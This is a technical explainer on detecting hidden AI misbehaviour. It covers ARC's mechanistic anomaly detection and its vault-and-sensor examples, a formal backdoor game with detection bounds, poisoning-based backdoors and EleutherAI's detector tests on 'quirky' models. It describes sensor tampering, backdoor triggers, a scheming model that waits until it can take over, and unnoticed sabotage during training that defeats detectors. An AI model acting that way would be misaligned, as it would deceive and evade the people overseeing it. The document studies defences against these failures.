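Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and each reports a diamond half the time. Both report a diamond 50% of the time, because both depend on whether the diamond is there. If they were independent, both would do so only 25% of the time. The difference of 0.25 is the covariance, and the argument "the diamond sets off both sensors" explains it.

The same method can in principle be applied to a whole network layer by layer, starting from the averages of the inputs. The simplest version gives some obviously wrong estimates. If a quantity is equally often 1 and −1, its average is 0, so the method first estimates its square as 0 × 0 = 0, although the square is always 1. Tracking variances and covariances corrects this. Each correction is a piece of the explanation, and a detector could test whether some collection of pieces explains 99.9% of the variation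 on the trusted set but fails on a new input.

A heuristic argument, unlike a proof, can mislead even if everything in it is true, because someone could report only the correlations that push an estimate up. Xu tentatively proposes fixing this by giving the estimator everything examined in the search for arguments, including what was discarded.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is another candidate. A researcher proposes which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the proposal implies that the replacement should make no difference. If the behaviour survives, the proposal has some support. ARC expected causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments to meet similar difficulties. Heuristic arguments are more ambitious because ARC wants to derive behaviour from the weights without relying on measured behaviour at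 any step.

### Good solutions can be abnormal too

A model that protects the diamond in a clever new way also does so for a new reason. If the trusted set contains no robberies, the rule may treat the first successful defence against a robber the same way as tampering. Christiano considers this problem more serious than the false alarms from small causes, and a developer can't fix it by adjusting the tolerance.

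One reply is to flag new behaviour for review. In Xu's version, the developer lists every mechanism seen in the trusted set, flags any others, and adds those that turn out to be harmless to the list. He hoped that after a million trusted samples the false-alarm rate would be around one in a million, because a more common mechanism would already have appeared.

That holds for any one mechanism, but it can fail badly for all of them together. Suppose a million harmless mechanisms are equally likely. After a million samples, the chance that the next case uses one that hasn't appeared yet is

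(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of harmless cases would still raise an alarm. The low false-alarm rate therefore depends on the model handling most new situations with a limited set of familiar procedures. Xu expects this to some extent, since a model that writes news reports should be able to describe the first coup it covers the same way it describes other events.

Review also takes time and competent reviewers. Christiano concedes that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that reviewers may be unable to judge a case even after an alarm. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth, which requires the AI to do something nobody has seen before.

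The more ambitious reply uses several sensors. We want the camera to show the diamond for the normal reason, which is that the diamond is there, but we don't mind why it is there. Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost a dollar each to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale report one. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond will select tampering with them for two dollars over building the wall for three.

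To catch this, the detector looks for explanations that account for both almost all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set and each sensor's reading on the new input. Of these, it picks the one that accounts for the least agreement on the new input. In the wall example, an explanation of either sensor's reading has to include the wall keeping the diamond in place. To explain the agreement on the trusted set, it also has to include the fact that a diamond in place sets off both sensors. Together, these facts explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the plan passes even though the wall is new.

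When a plan tampers with the sensors, lever four explains the camera's reading and lever five explains the scale's. The two sensors were so rarely wrong together in the trusted set that an explanation can leave out that combination. Such an explanation accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the plan.

Such an explanation implies that the camera reports a diamond and that the scale does, without implying that both do. No ordinary probability distribution allows this, which is one of Xu's reasons for wanting something looser. Filan also objected that the AI's goal of making it look as if there is a diamond could explain both false readings at once. Xu answered that the explanation would have to include how each sensor was manipulated, but said he found this part confusing. Whether the scheme works depends on the details of explanations that nobody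 has yet, and Christiano had mostly set it aside in 2022 for that reason.

### Removing half of a plan

A related proposal relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Tampering that is only partly carried out tends to produce conflicting sensor readings, whereas an incomplete attempt at protection fails without that conflict. A detector could remove some of a plan's actions, have the model predict the outcome, and flag the plan if the predicted readings conflict.

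For example, if we remove lever five from the tampering plan, the camera shows a diamond but the scale doesn't register one, so the detector flags the plan. If we remove a lever from the wall plan, the robber takes the diamond and both sensors show that it is gone. The outcome is bad, but the plan passes because their readings match. Unlike the tolerance rule, this test doesn't penalise the wall plan for being new.

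This approach is easy to defeat, though. Suppose a single action hires someone to tamper with both sensors. Removing that action removes all the tampering, so no partial version is left to reveal the plan. The detector would have to remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as the hired person's visit to the scale, so it would need an explanation again.

The test can also flag an honest plan. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and falsify both sensors, the camera and the scale, and the AI stops all three attempts. If we remove the actions that protect the diamond and the camera but keep those that protect the scale, the camera falsely reports a diamond and the scale correctly reports none. The readings conflict even though the AI tampered with nothing.

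The computation an exhaustive search requires is a smaller concern. Five actions have only 32 subsets, but forty have about 1.1 trillion, so a detector would need a good way to choose which subsets to try.

### When betrayal has the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is also supposed to catch a schemer, a model that behaves well only until it can get away with pursuing its own aims. Christiano hopes that a schemer's good and bad behaviour have different causes. During training, its answers would vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it acts against its developers, its answers would vary because of its strategy.

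Filan's counterexample was a model that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and checks the date to decide how to act. If training stops at day 40, the model follows the same plan during training and on the day it takes over, so it's unclear why day 50 should count as an anomaly. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the good behaviour must include the fact that the date check always returned "before day 50". That fact no longer holds on day 50, so the detector can flag the case without predicting what the model will do.

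The same reasoning would flag a harmless model trained on dates up to 2023 when it first encountered a date in 2024. Xu acknowledged this drawback. A less detailed explanation might avoid the false alarm, but a former ARC researcher has objected that it could miss the betrayal, because a schemer does whatever best serves its long-term power both in training and afterwards.

Xu's reply seems right for a model with an explicit date check, because the result of the check is a definite step in the computation. It is less convincing for a model that estimates its chance of success through thousands of small computations, since those will vary during training too. The explanations must be detailed enough to separate "it can't succeed yet" from "it can succeed now", but not so detailed that the detector flags every new year as an anomaly. Nobody has said how to find that level of detail or shown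 that it exists for every model.

A schemer could also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. If these acts made up 3% of the cases and the developer chose a tolerance of 2%, every plausibly good set might have to include the reason behind them, and later sabotage done for the same reason would not be flagged.

### Where the work stands

In 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that the approach wouldn't work at all. He gave a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years.

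ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 but has since shifted its attention. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer lists the method as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He writes, giving his own view, that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

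ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. One of its algorithms estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs, and is more efficient than running the network on samples. The result holds on average over networks with random weights. Training gives weights structure, and Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to account for structure.

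Christiano is more hopeful about the wider programme. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, which he says nobody can do for current large models. He still thinks explanations could help define what a model should aim for in terms of the causes of what we observe, as in the vault example. But ARC has done little work on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

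Researchers have built detectors that look for unusual activations without using explanations, but Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found none that worked across all the models and tasks they tested in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. As a simpler version of the theoretical problem, Christiano suggested testing any proposed method on planted backdoors, where the researcher knows that two different mechanisms exist and which inputs use each. The test becomes a game with precise rules if the defender must commit to a method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor.

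## When a hidden trigger can be detected in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, defined a game between an attacker and a defender precisely enough to prove who wins it. The defender commits to a detection method first, and the attacker knows the method. Models in the game are functions that answer 0 or 1, and they come from a known class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

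1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must answer differently from f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender accepts or rejects.

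The defender sees the function's full description, which for a neural network means every weight, and can draw further inputs from D. In both cases the input is a random draw from D, so a detector that looks only at the input wins half the time, no better than guessing. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore useless, and the defender has to find something odd in how the function processes the input.

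A backdoor is much easier to defend against when the defender has a particular input to judge. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cites an earlier cryptographic construction in which no efficient defender can tell a backdoored model from an ordinary one, even with access to the weights. But a defender who is given an input can defeat that backdoor by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input, provided the model is smooth enough.

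### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which the functions disagree as the trigger. Nothing would distinguish the original from the backdoored version, because the attacker could just as well have swapped the two.

Detection can also depend on the attacker choosing f before learning the trigger. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. If the attacker learns that the trigger is input 417 before choosing f, they can choose an f that outputs 1 on 417 and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and can only guess whether the function is f or f*.

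Now suppose the attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger, and puts its 1 on input 250. If the trigger is 417, the only function in the class that differs from f there is the one with its 1 on 417. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1. An ordinary function returns 1 on only one input in a thousand, and the method misses the backdoor only if the trigger is 250, so the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

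Real attackers choose their own triggers, as with "Quartz ledger:" in the capital-cities model. The game's guarantees don't cover such backdoors, although the same defences might still work. However, the game lets the attacker choose the distribution, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that this makes defence harder than it would be with a fixed one.

### A defender with unlimited computation

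How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class outputs exactly those values. The class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of this flexibility, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Functions that output 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 for the rest have VC dimension 1. They shatter the single number 3, because the cut-off can lie on either side of it. But they can't shatter 3 and 5 together, because no cut-off gives 1 for 3 and 0 for 5, and the same holds for any other pair. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2, because they can produce all four combinations on two numbers but never 1, 0, 1 on three numbers in increasing order.

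Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that, as long as these figures are above one half, the best method's guaranteed chance of winning lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε.

With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the defender's success rate is between 98.5% and 99.96%. Detection is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d, but when ε is much larger than 1/d, the attacker can keep the defender from doing better than random guessing.

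The defender wins by learning the function again. They draw a random sample of inputs, record the suspect function's answers, and use them to predict its answer on the suspect input. If f and f* agree on every sampled input, the recorded answers are also f's, and the prediction is a good guess at f's answer. A larger sample improves the prediction but is more likely to include a tampered answer. In the example above, the proof uses samples of 2,000, each with at most a 20% chance of including a tampered answer. The prediction from an untampered sample is wrong on at most 0.5% of random inputs. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the suspect input if most predictions contradict the function's actual answer.

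The trigger's randomness matters because the predictions are rarely wrong on average over D, but an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could pick an input on which they are usually wrong.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set. For every combination of answers on that set, the class contains a function that gives those answers, so the attacker can change one answer and get another function that looks just as normal.

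For neural networks, ε must be extremely small. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a piecewise linear network with W weights in L layers grows roughly as W × L × log W. Ignoring constant factors, a million weights in ten layers give about 200 million. For the bound above to guarantee a 95% chance of winning, ε would have to be below about one in 60 billion, though this is a worst-case figure. ARC notes that networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, and a defence based on learning would benefit from that too.

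### A defender with limited computation

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. A usable detector has to run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in the class under every distribution, the defender can use it in place of the slow method and defend in polynomial time, as long as ε is small enough. However, the proof requires 922 rounds of learning for a 99% chance of winning, which is impractical for a large language model.

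A class of functions can also be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues constructed a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a second function close enough to the first to serve as a backdoor. The example is contrived, and the researchers don't know of a natural one.

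Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The detector rejects inputs that reach very deep leaves.

Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and the detector rejects any input whose leaf is at depth 14 or more, meaning that the leaf receives no more than one input in 10,000. An ordinary input lands on such a leaf at most 100 × 0.0001 = 1% of the time. If the trigger's leaf is shallow in both f and f*, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves. These inputs make up more than 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁸ of all inputs, which exceeds the allowed disagreement if ε is below 10⁻⁸. The trigger's leaf in f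 is almost always shallow, so its leaf in f* must almost always be deep.

This detector evaluates the tree once, on the suspect input, and needs no other examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function reached its answer. The detector resembles mechanistic anomaly detection on a small scale and provably works, although the proof assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed.

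Checking every part of a larger computation for unusual activity can miss a backdoor, as an example found by Thomas Read shows. His two logical formulas disagree on only one input, the trigger. In the backdoored formula, every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight on random data, so no gate receives a rare combination on the trigger. If we rewrite the same formula in an equivalent form, one part of it is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. A detector that scores each component of a network separately could miss a backdoor for the same reason, and it may first need to find a better description of the computation.

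No efficient defence exists for general circuits if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is an efficient way to rewrite circuits so that, if two circuits behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Christiano and colleagues used these assumptions to construct a function f with random-looking outputs and a function f* that differs from f only on the trigger. Even with the complete circuit, an efficient defender does only negligibly better than a coin toss.

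A defender with unlimited computing time would win this game almost every time. Circuits described in R bits compute at most 2ᴿ different functions, so the VC dimension d of this class is at most R. With a million-bit description and 100-bit inputs, 15dε is at most about 10⁻²³. The circuit contains evidence of tampering, but a defender with limited computing time would take too long to find it.

ARC treats circuits and neural networks as essentially equally expressive, so no efficient detector can be guaranteed to work on every network an attacker might write. Whether a narrower class, circuits of polynomial size but only logarithmic depth, is defendable remains an open question. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that, without assumptions about the data distribution, repairing a model without looking for the backdoor can't in general be faster than learning a clean model from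 scratch, apart from constant factors.

### How the backdoor got in

The attacker in the circuit theorem writes the backdoored function directly. Many attackers can only tamper with training data, which restricts what they can plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a trigger rule that reaches the model only through the labels of tampered examples. A training run that plants such a rule has learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the run and recover the rule, so an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

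Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the attacked models and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new sequences, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

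However, a threat-agnostic defender doesn't have labelled triggers. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for possible triggers. It supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined a few strings, but with ten strings, most runs did not succeed within the sample limit. The defender also had to know what the failure looked like, because the method searched for inputs that produce one particular response. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when someone has seen the bad behaviour and wants to block every variant of its trigger.

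A model's origin matters as much as its size to someone building a detector. A developer who trained the model with trusted code has some reason to assume that an attacker could have tampered only with the training data. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger has no such reason, because known cryptographic backdoors are inserted through the weights or the randomness used in training.

### A model that behaves well only while watched

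ARC studied the game partly as an analogy for scheming, which it calls deceptive alignment. In the analogy, f is the well-behaved model that the developer wanted, f* is the deceptive model, and the trigger is a clue that training is over. Scheming involves no attacker, so ordinary training takes the attacker's place.

Parts of this comparison fit well. Both models behave alike during training, and catching the deceptive one as it misbehaves could be enough if the developer can still block its action. ARC also argues that ε would be small compared with 1/d, because otherwise the two models would disagree often enough for training to remove the deception. But ε measures disagreement on the training distribution, and a clue that is almost absent there could appear in every request after release.

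ARC itself identifies the random trigger as the main flaw. The defence depends on the trigger being random, but a deceptive model would decide when to act by reasoning carefully about its situation. Retraining is also a poor remedy, because the new model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. If every model in the vote has learned to wait for the same clue, they will all agree with the suspect answer. Other methods that look for a more "normal" function near the suspect one may have the same problem, since training might favour deceptive strategies because they are general.

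A mechanistic defence may transfer better. If a detector could recognise the step by which a model concludes that it is in training, it wouldn't matter whether an attacker or ordinary training had put that step there. Decision trees are the only natural example with a proof so far, and they are very different from language models.

The obfuscation theorem carries over only loosely to ordinary training, which is very unlikely to produce anything like the cryptographic construction. Still, trained networks are hard enough to understand that they may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, the developer can watch the training. In the construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) suggests that researchers examine the training data and the model during training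 to see when the unwanted behaviour arises.

A record of training helps the defender less than a key, which lets the defender compute the original function's answer and compare it with the model's. A training record contains no such answer, and the developer would still have to work out which of many changes to the weights mattered. ARC claims only that a training record might make detection feasible, and proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

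## Fitting an anomaly detector to a model's activations

Existing anomaly detectors for language models describe what a model's internals normally look like and flag inputs that produce something different. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested many versions of this idea on models with a planted fault.

To build an anomaly detector, a developer starts with a trusted set of inputs, such as questions easy enough for a person to check the model's answers. The developer runs the model on each input and records features, which are numbers taken from inside the network. The developer then fits a statistical description to these numbers and scores each new input by how badly its features match that description. Usually the fitting and scoring are done separately for each layer, and the layers' scores are then combined.

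The covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis formula can be hard to estimate. For a layer with 4,096 activations, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the trusted set contains fewer examples than there are activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a constant to each diagonal entry so that the matrix can be inverted. Another option is to measure distance only along the directions in which the trusted examples vary most, but then the detector misses changes in any other direction.

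### Which features to record

The simplest features are the activations themselves, usually from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. They reflect what the model has computed so far, whether or not it affects the answer. If the activations encode that a question is in capital letters, a detector fitted to them might flag the question even when the capitals have no effect on the answer.

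Attribution patching tries to capture only what affects the output. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and S is its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". We could measure a component's contribution by replacing its output a with its average output ā and seeing how S changes. Doing this exactly would take a separate run for every component, so attribution patching estimates the change from the slope of S:

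ΔS ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a.

If a component's output is (2, 1), its average is (1, 1) and the slopes are (0.5, −3), the estimated change is −1 × 0.5 + 0 × −3 = −0.5. The component is therefore pushing the answer towards "Yes" by about half a point. EleutherAI estimated this effect for every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and used the effects as features. A variant called probe shift used the effect on a small probe that predicts the model's answer from an inner layer.

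These features come closer to the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection than raw activations do. But they rely on a linear estimate, and features based on attention heads leave out the rest of each layer.

A third option is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something meaningful. If so, an unusual combination of concepts might be easier to spot in the features than in the raw activations, where many concepts share the same numbers.

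### How to score a new case

Mahalanobis distance needs only one average here, because the trusted set isn't divided into classes. It works best when the trusted examples form a single cloud. If they instead form two tight clusters, around −5 and 5, a new point at 0 is at the overall average, so it gets the lowest possible anomaly score even though no trusted example is near it.

The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing a point's distance from its nearest trusted neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If a new point is 5 units from its neighbours, and they are typically 0.5 units from theirs, it scores roughly 10, while an ordinary point scores about 1. A sparse autoencoder allows an even simpler score, the number of features active on the new input that were never active on the trusted set.

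All of these are online scores, which a detector can compute for each input as it arrives. An offline detector runs after a whole batch has arrived and uses the batch itself to find where the anomalies might be. Each example is labeled as either trusted or from the batch, but there are no labels for which examples in the batch are anomalous.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that anomalies are shifted from normal cases by 6.4 in one direction. Anyone who knew the direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in all 4,096 directions, so for normal cases it averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. The shift raises that average by only 41, so the AUROC is about 0.62.

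If half of a large batch is anomalous, the batch has a variance of about 11 along the direction of the shift and 1 in every other direction, so that direction stands out. EleutherAI's best offline score, quantum entropy, uses this difference. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has equal variance in every direction, finds the direction in which the batch varies most, and combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

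The method depends on anomalies being common in the batch. If one case in a thousand is anomalous, the variance along the crucial direction is only 1.04, which is hard to tell from noise. EleutherAI also notes that offline detection may lose its advantage when there are more kinds of anomaly than examples of them. An offline detector can't stop the first failure, so it suits a developer who can tolerate some failures while collecting a batch.

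### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI's tests use "quirky" language models, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and uses a faulty rule when the name is Bob. For instance, when a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model checks whether the city's longitude is greater than zero, which gives the right answer for Berlin but the wrong one for New York. In the addition task, the model accepts a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high.

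The researchers wrote twelve such tasks and trained eight language models on each task separately, producing 96 quirky models. They fitted the detector only to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each task, and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The detector had to flag the change in how the model answered without flagging the increase in difficulty. This test imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's work only on simple cases.

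The first detector used a probe at each layer, trained on Alice's easy questions to predict her answer. It then measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probes' outputs across all layers and the trusted average. Mallen and colleagues tried seven kinds of probe, and the average AUROC over eleven tasks ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. They left out the task about city populations because its easy questions all had the same answer. Detection was close to perfect on most tasks where the models had clearly learned the quirk.

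A detector could have achieved these scores without any information about how the model reached its answer. Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so flagging every prompt without "Alice" would give a perfect score.

### Adding more names

EleutherAI made the test harder by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the last twelve names from each group. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so a new name was no longer a sign of an anomaly.

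Scores fell, on some tasks by a lot. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, results were equal or worse on every task except modular addition. The original two-stage detector also did significantly worse, although EleutherAI had expected a good probe to ignore the name. Johnston and colleagues say the drop supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors had picked up the name label.

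The new names weaken the shortcut but can't remove it. During training, a quirky model sees all 32 names and has to learn which group each belongs to in order to choose the right way to answer. Its activations probably represent the name's group, and a detector may react to that instead of to the faulty rule.

### Results on two models

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral 7B and kept Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and more capable model, as a check. Mistral is therefore part of the design set and Llama isn't, at least for the methods chosen in the first round. The average AUROC values in the 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues were:

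| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution patching, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
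| Sparse autoencoder, number of new features | – | 0.737 |

Quantum entropy scores highest on both models, which fits the argument for offline detection. Features meant to capture mechanism lead slightly among the online scores on Mistral but not on Llama. Even the lead on Mistral is doubtful, because Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.871 in EleutherAI's first report, higher than any attribution-based detector there. The team's summary, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, concludes that none of the new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

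The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the quantum entropy scores, combined across layers:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each arithmetic task | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |

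On Llama, the detector scores below 0.8 on every task outside arithmetic. Some of these scores are low because Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere and science questions, so it used no faulty rule for the detector to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such pairs of model and task from their results, along with modular addition on Mistral.

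The published averages don't reflect that exclusion. Llama's average of 0.791 across ten tasks includes the hemisphere and science questions, and without them it rises to 0.862. Dropping modular addition lowers Mistral's average from 0.936 to 0.928. These exclusions shrink the gap between the two models from about 0.15 to 0.07, so a good part of Llama's lower average comes from tasks where there was little or nothing to detect.

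The remaining failures, on populations and sentiment, are more worrying because Llama did learn the quirk for both. The best detector was close to guessing on populations and mediocre on sentiment. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* takes this as a sign that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it. The group later gave the work lower priority.

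### Why the same detector fails on another model

One explanation is that Llama's quirks were weaker. Llama was less confident than Mistral outside arithmetic, and its answers for Bob leaned towards the truth. Detection was generally worse where the quirk was weak, but some weak quirks were detected well and some strong ones poorly.

The distance between normal and anomalous activations explained the results better. EleutherAI measured it at each layer as

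S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower values than Mistral.

The earlier example with 4,096 activations suggests why the change is so steep. A shift of 6.4 corresponds to an S of 0.01 and gives Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of about 0.62. If S is 0.1, the calculated AUROC is more than 0.99. Real activations are correlated and don't all vary equally, so the example is only a rough match.

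*DUP* (2025), a method for finding and removing backdoors in language models, relies on a similar observation. It detects backdoors better at layers that separate classes more strongly, so it combines Mahalanobis distances from selected layers only. However, a defender can't calculate S in advance, because it requires labelled anomalies. EleutherAI tested the spread of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no labels, but found only a weak correlation.

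Nobody knows whether the difference between Mistral and Llama is part of a trend. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more text might make anomalies harder to detect, but two models are too few to tell. Mallen and colleagues had found no significant variation across their eight models, although they used the easier test with two names.

Some newer evidence also links the anomaly score to the strength of the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tracked an anomaly score while a backdoor was trained into a model. The score crossed the top-5% threshold within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many inputs without the trigger, and kept rising until the backdoor was stable. A detector may therefore detect a planted behaviour before it works properly, at least when it is as distinct as this one.

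### Combining detectors

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROC values across tasks and layers. The values for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, with both detectors using activations, and 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse autoencoder features. The researchers suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. If so, combining several weak detectors may not produce a strong one.

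The correlation shows that these detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, so adding a second one is unlikely to help on a task where the first does no better than chance. But it doesn't show that they flag the same examples. Suppose two detectors each catch 60% of the bad cases on some task. Together they catch 60% if they miss the same cases, and 84% if their misses are independent. Either result is compatible with a correlation of 0.97 between task scores. To find out how much their misses overlap, a developer would have to compare the alarms case by case, at a fixed false-alarm rate.

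Attribution patching looked like a better method to combine with activations, since its local outlier factor scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance on activations. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, it scored 0.957 on Mistral, while the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.513. Activations also outperformed attribution patching in some cases, though less often.

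EleutherAI tried two ways of combining activations with attribution features, using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. Joining the two lists of features scored 0.997 on the hemisphere task but a useless 0.468 on the sentence task. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.851 and 0.909, respectively. Over all tasks, the joined features averaged 0.850 and the averaged scores 0.843, both below the 0.871 for activations alone. The two kinds of feature seem to carry different information, but a defender without labelled anomalies can't tell which to trust on a new task.

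### Unusual activations and faulty reasons

A high anomaly score means that a model's internals look unusual, but not necessarily that the model used a different mechanism. The quirky models provide examples of one occurring without the other.

On modular addition, the quantum entropy detector separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts perfectly on Mistral (AUROC 1.000), although Mistral had failed to learn the quirk. Since the model wasn't using the faulty rule, the detector can hardly have been recognising it, and was more likely reacting to the type of name. A developer who saw only the AUROC would count this as a success.

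The science questions show the opposite problem. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, and over 99% were "false" in the test set. A "false" answer therefore looked unusual to the detector whether Alice or Bob gave it, so the score was little help in identifying which rule the model had used. The imbalance was an accident, but Johnston and colleagues kept the task to see how well detectors would work under such a shift.

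The two kinds of change can sometimes be seen separately. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at layer 16 for the population task, the direction of greatest variation separated anomalous from normal examples. The second direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. A distance score adds the two together, and the trusted set contains no information showing that only the first should raise an alarm.

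The results on questions where Alice and Bob agree are harder to interpret. The faulty rule gives the right answer on these questions, so the output can't reveal that the model used it. Quantum entropy still reached 0.926, compared with 0.964 on questions where the two disagree. A mechanistic detector should score well on these questions, but so would a detector that recognised only the type of name.

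EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and found a possible piece of the mechanism that switches the model's behaviour. It was a connection between two late parts of the network, and it seemed to play a large role on several tasks. Neither part is an attention head, so the attribution features, which covered only attention heads, couldn't have revealed it. Finding it also required known examples of the anomaly.

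*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggested testing sparse autoencoders in this way. When EleutherAI did so, the autoencoders performed about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance. However, they had been trained on the original Llama model, so they may have had no features for a quirk added later. The paper also warns that benchmarks of this kind don't measure understanding. A good score on quirky models is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a scheming model, which nobody would have trained explicitly to misbehave.

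### Tests on other failures

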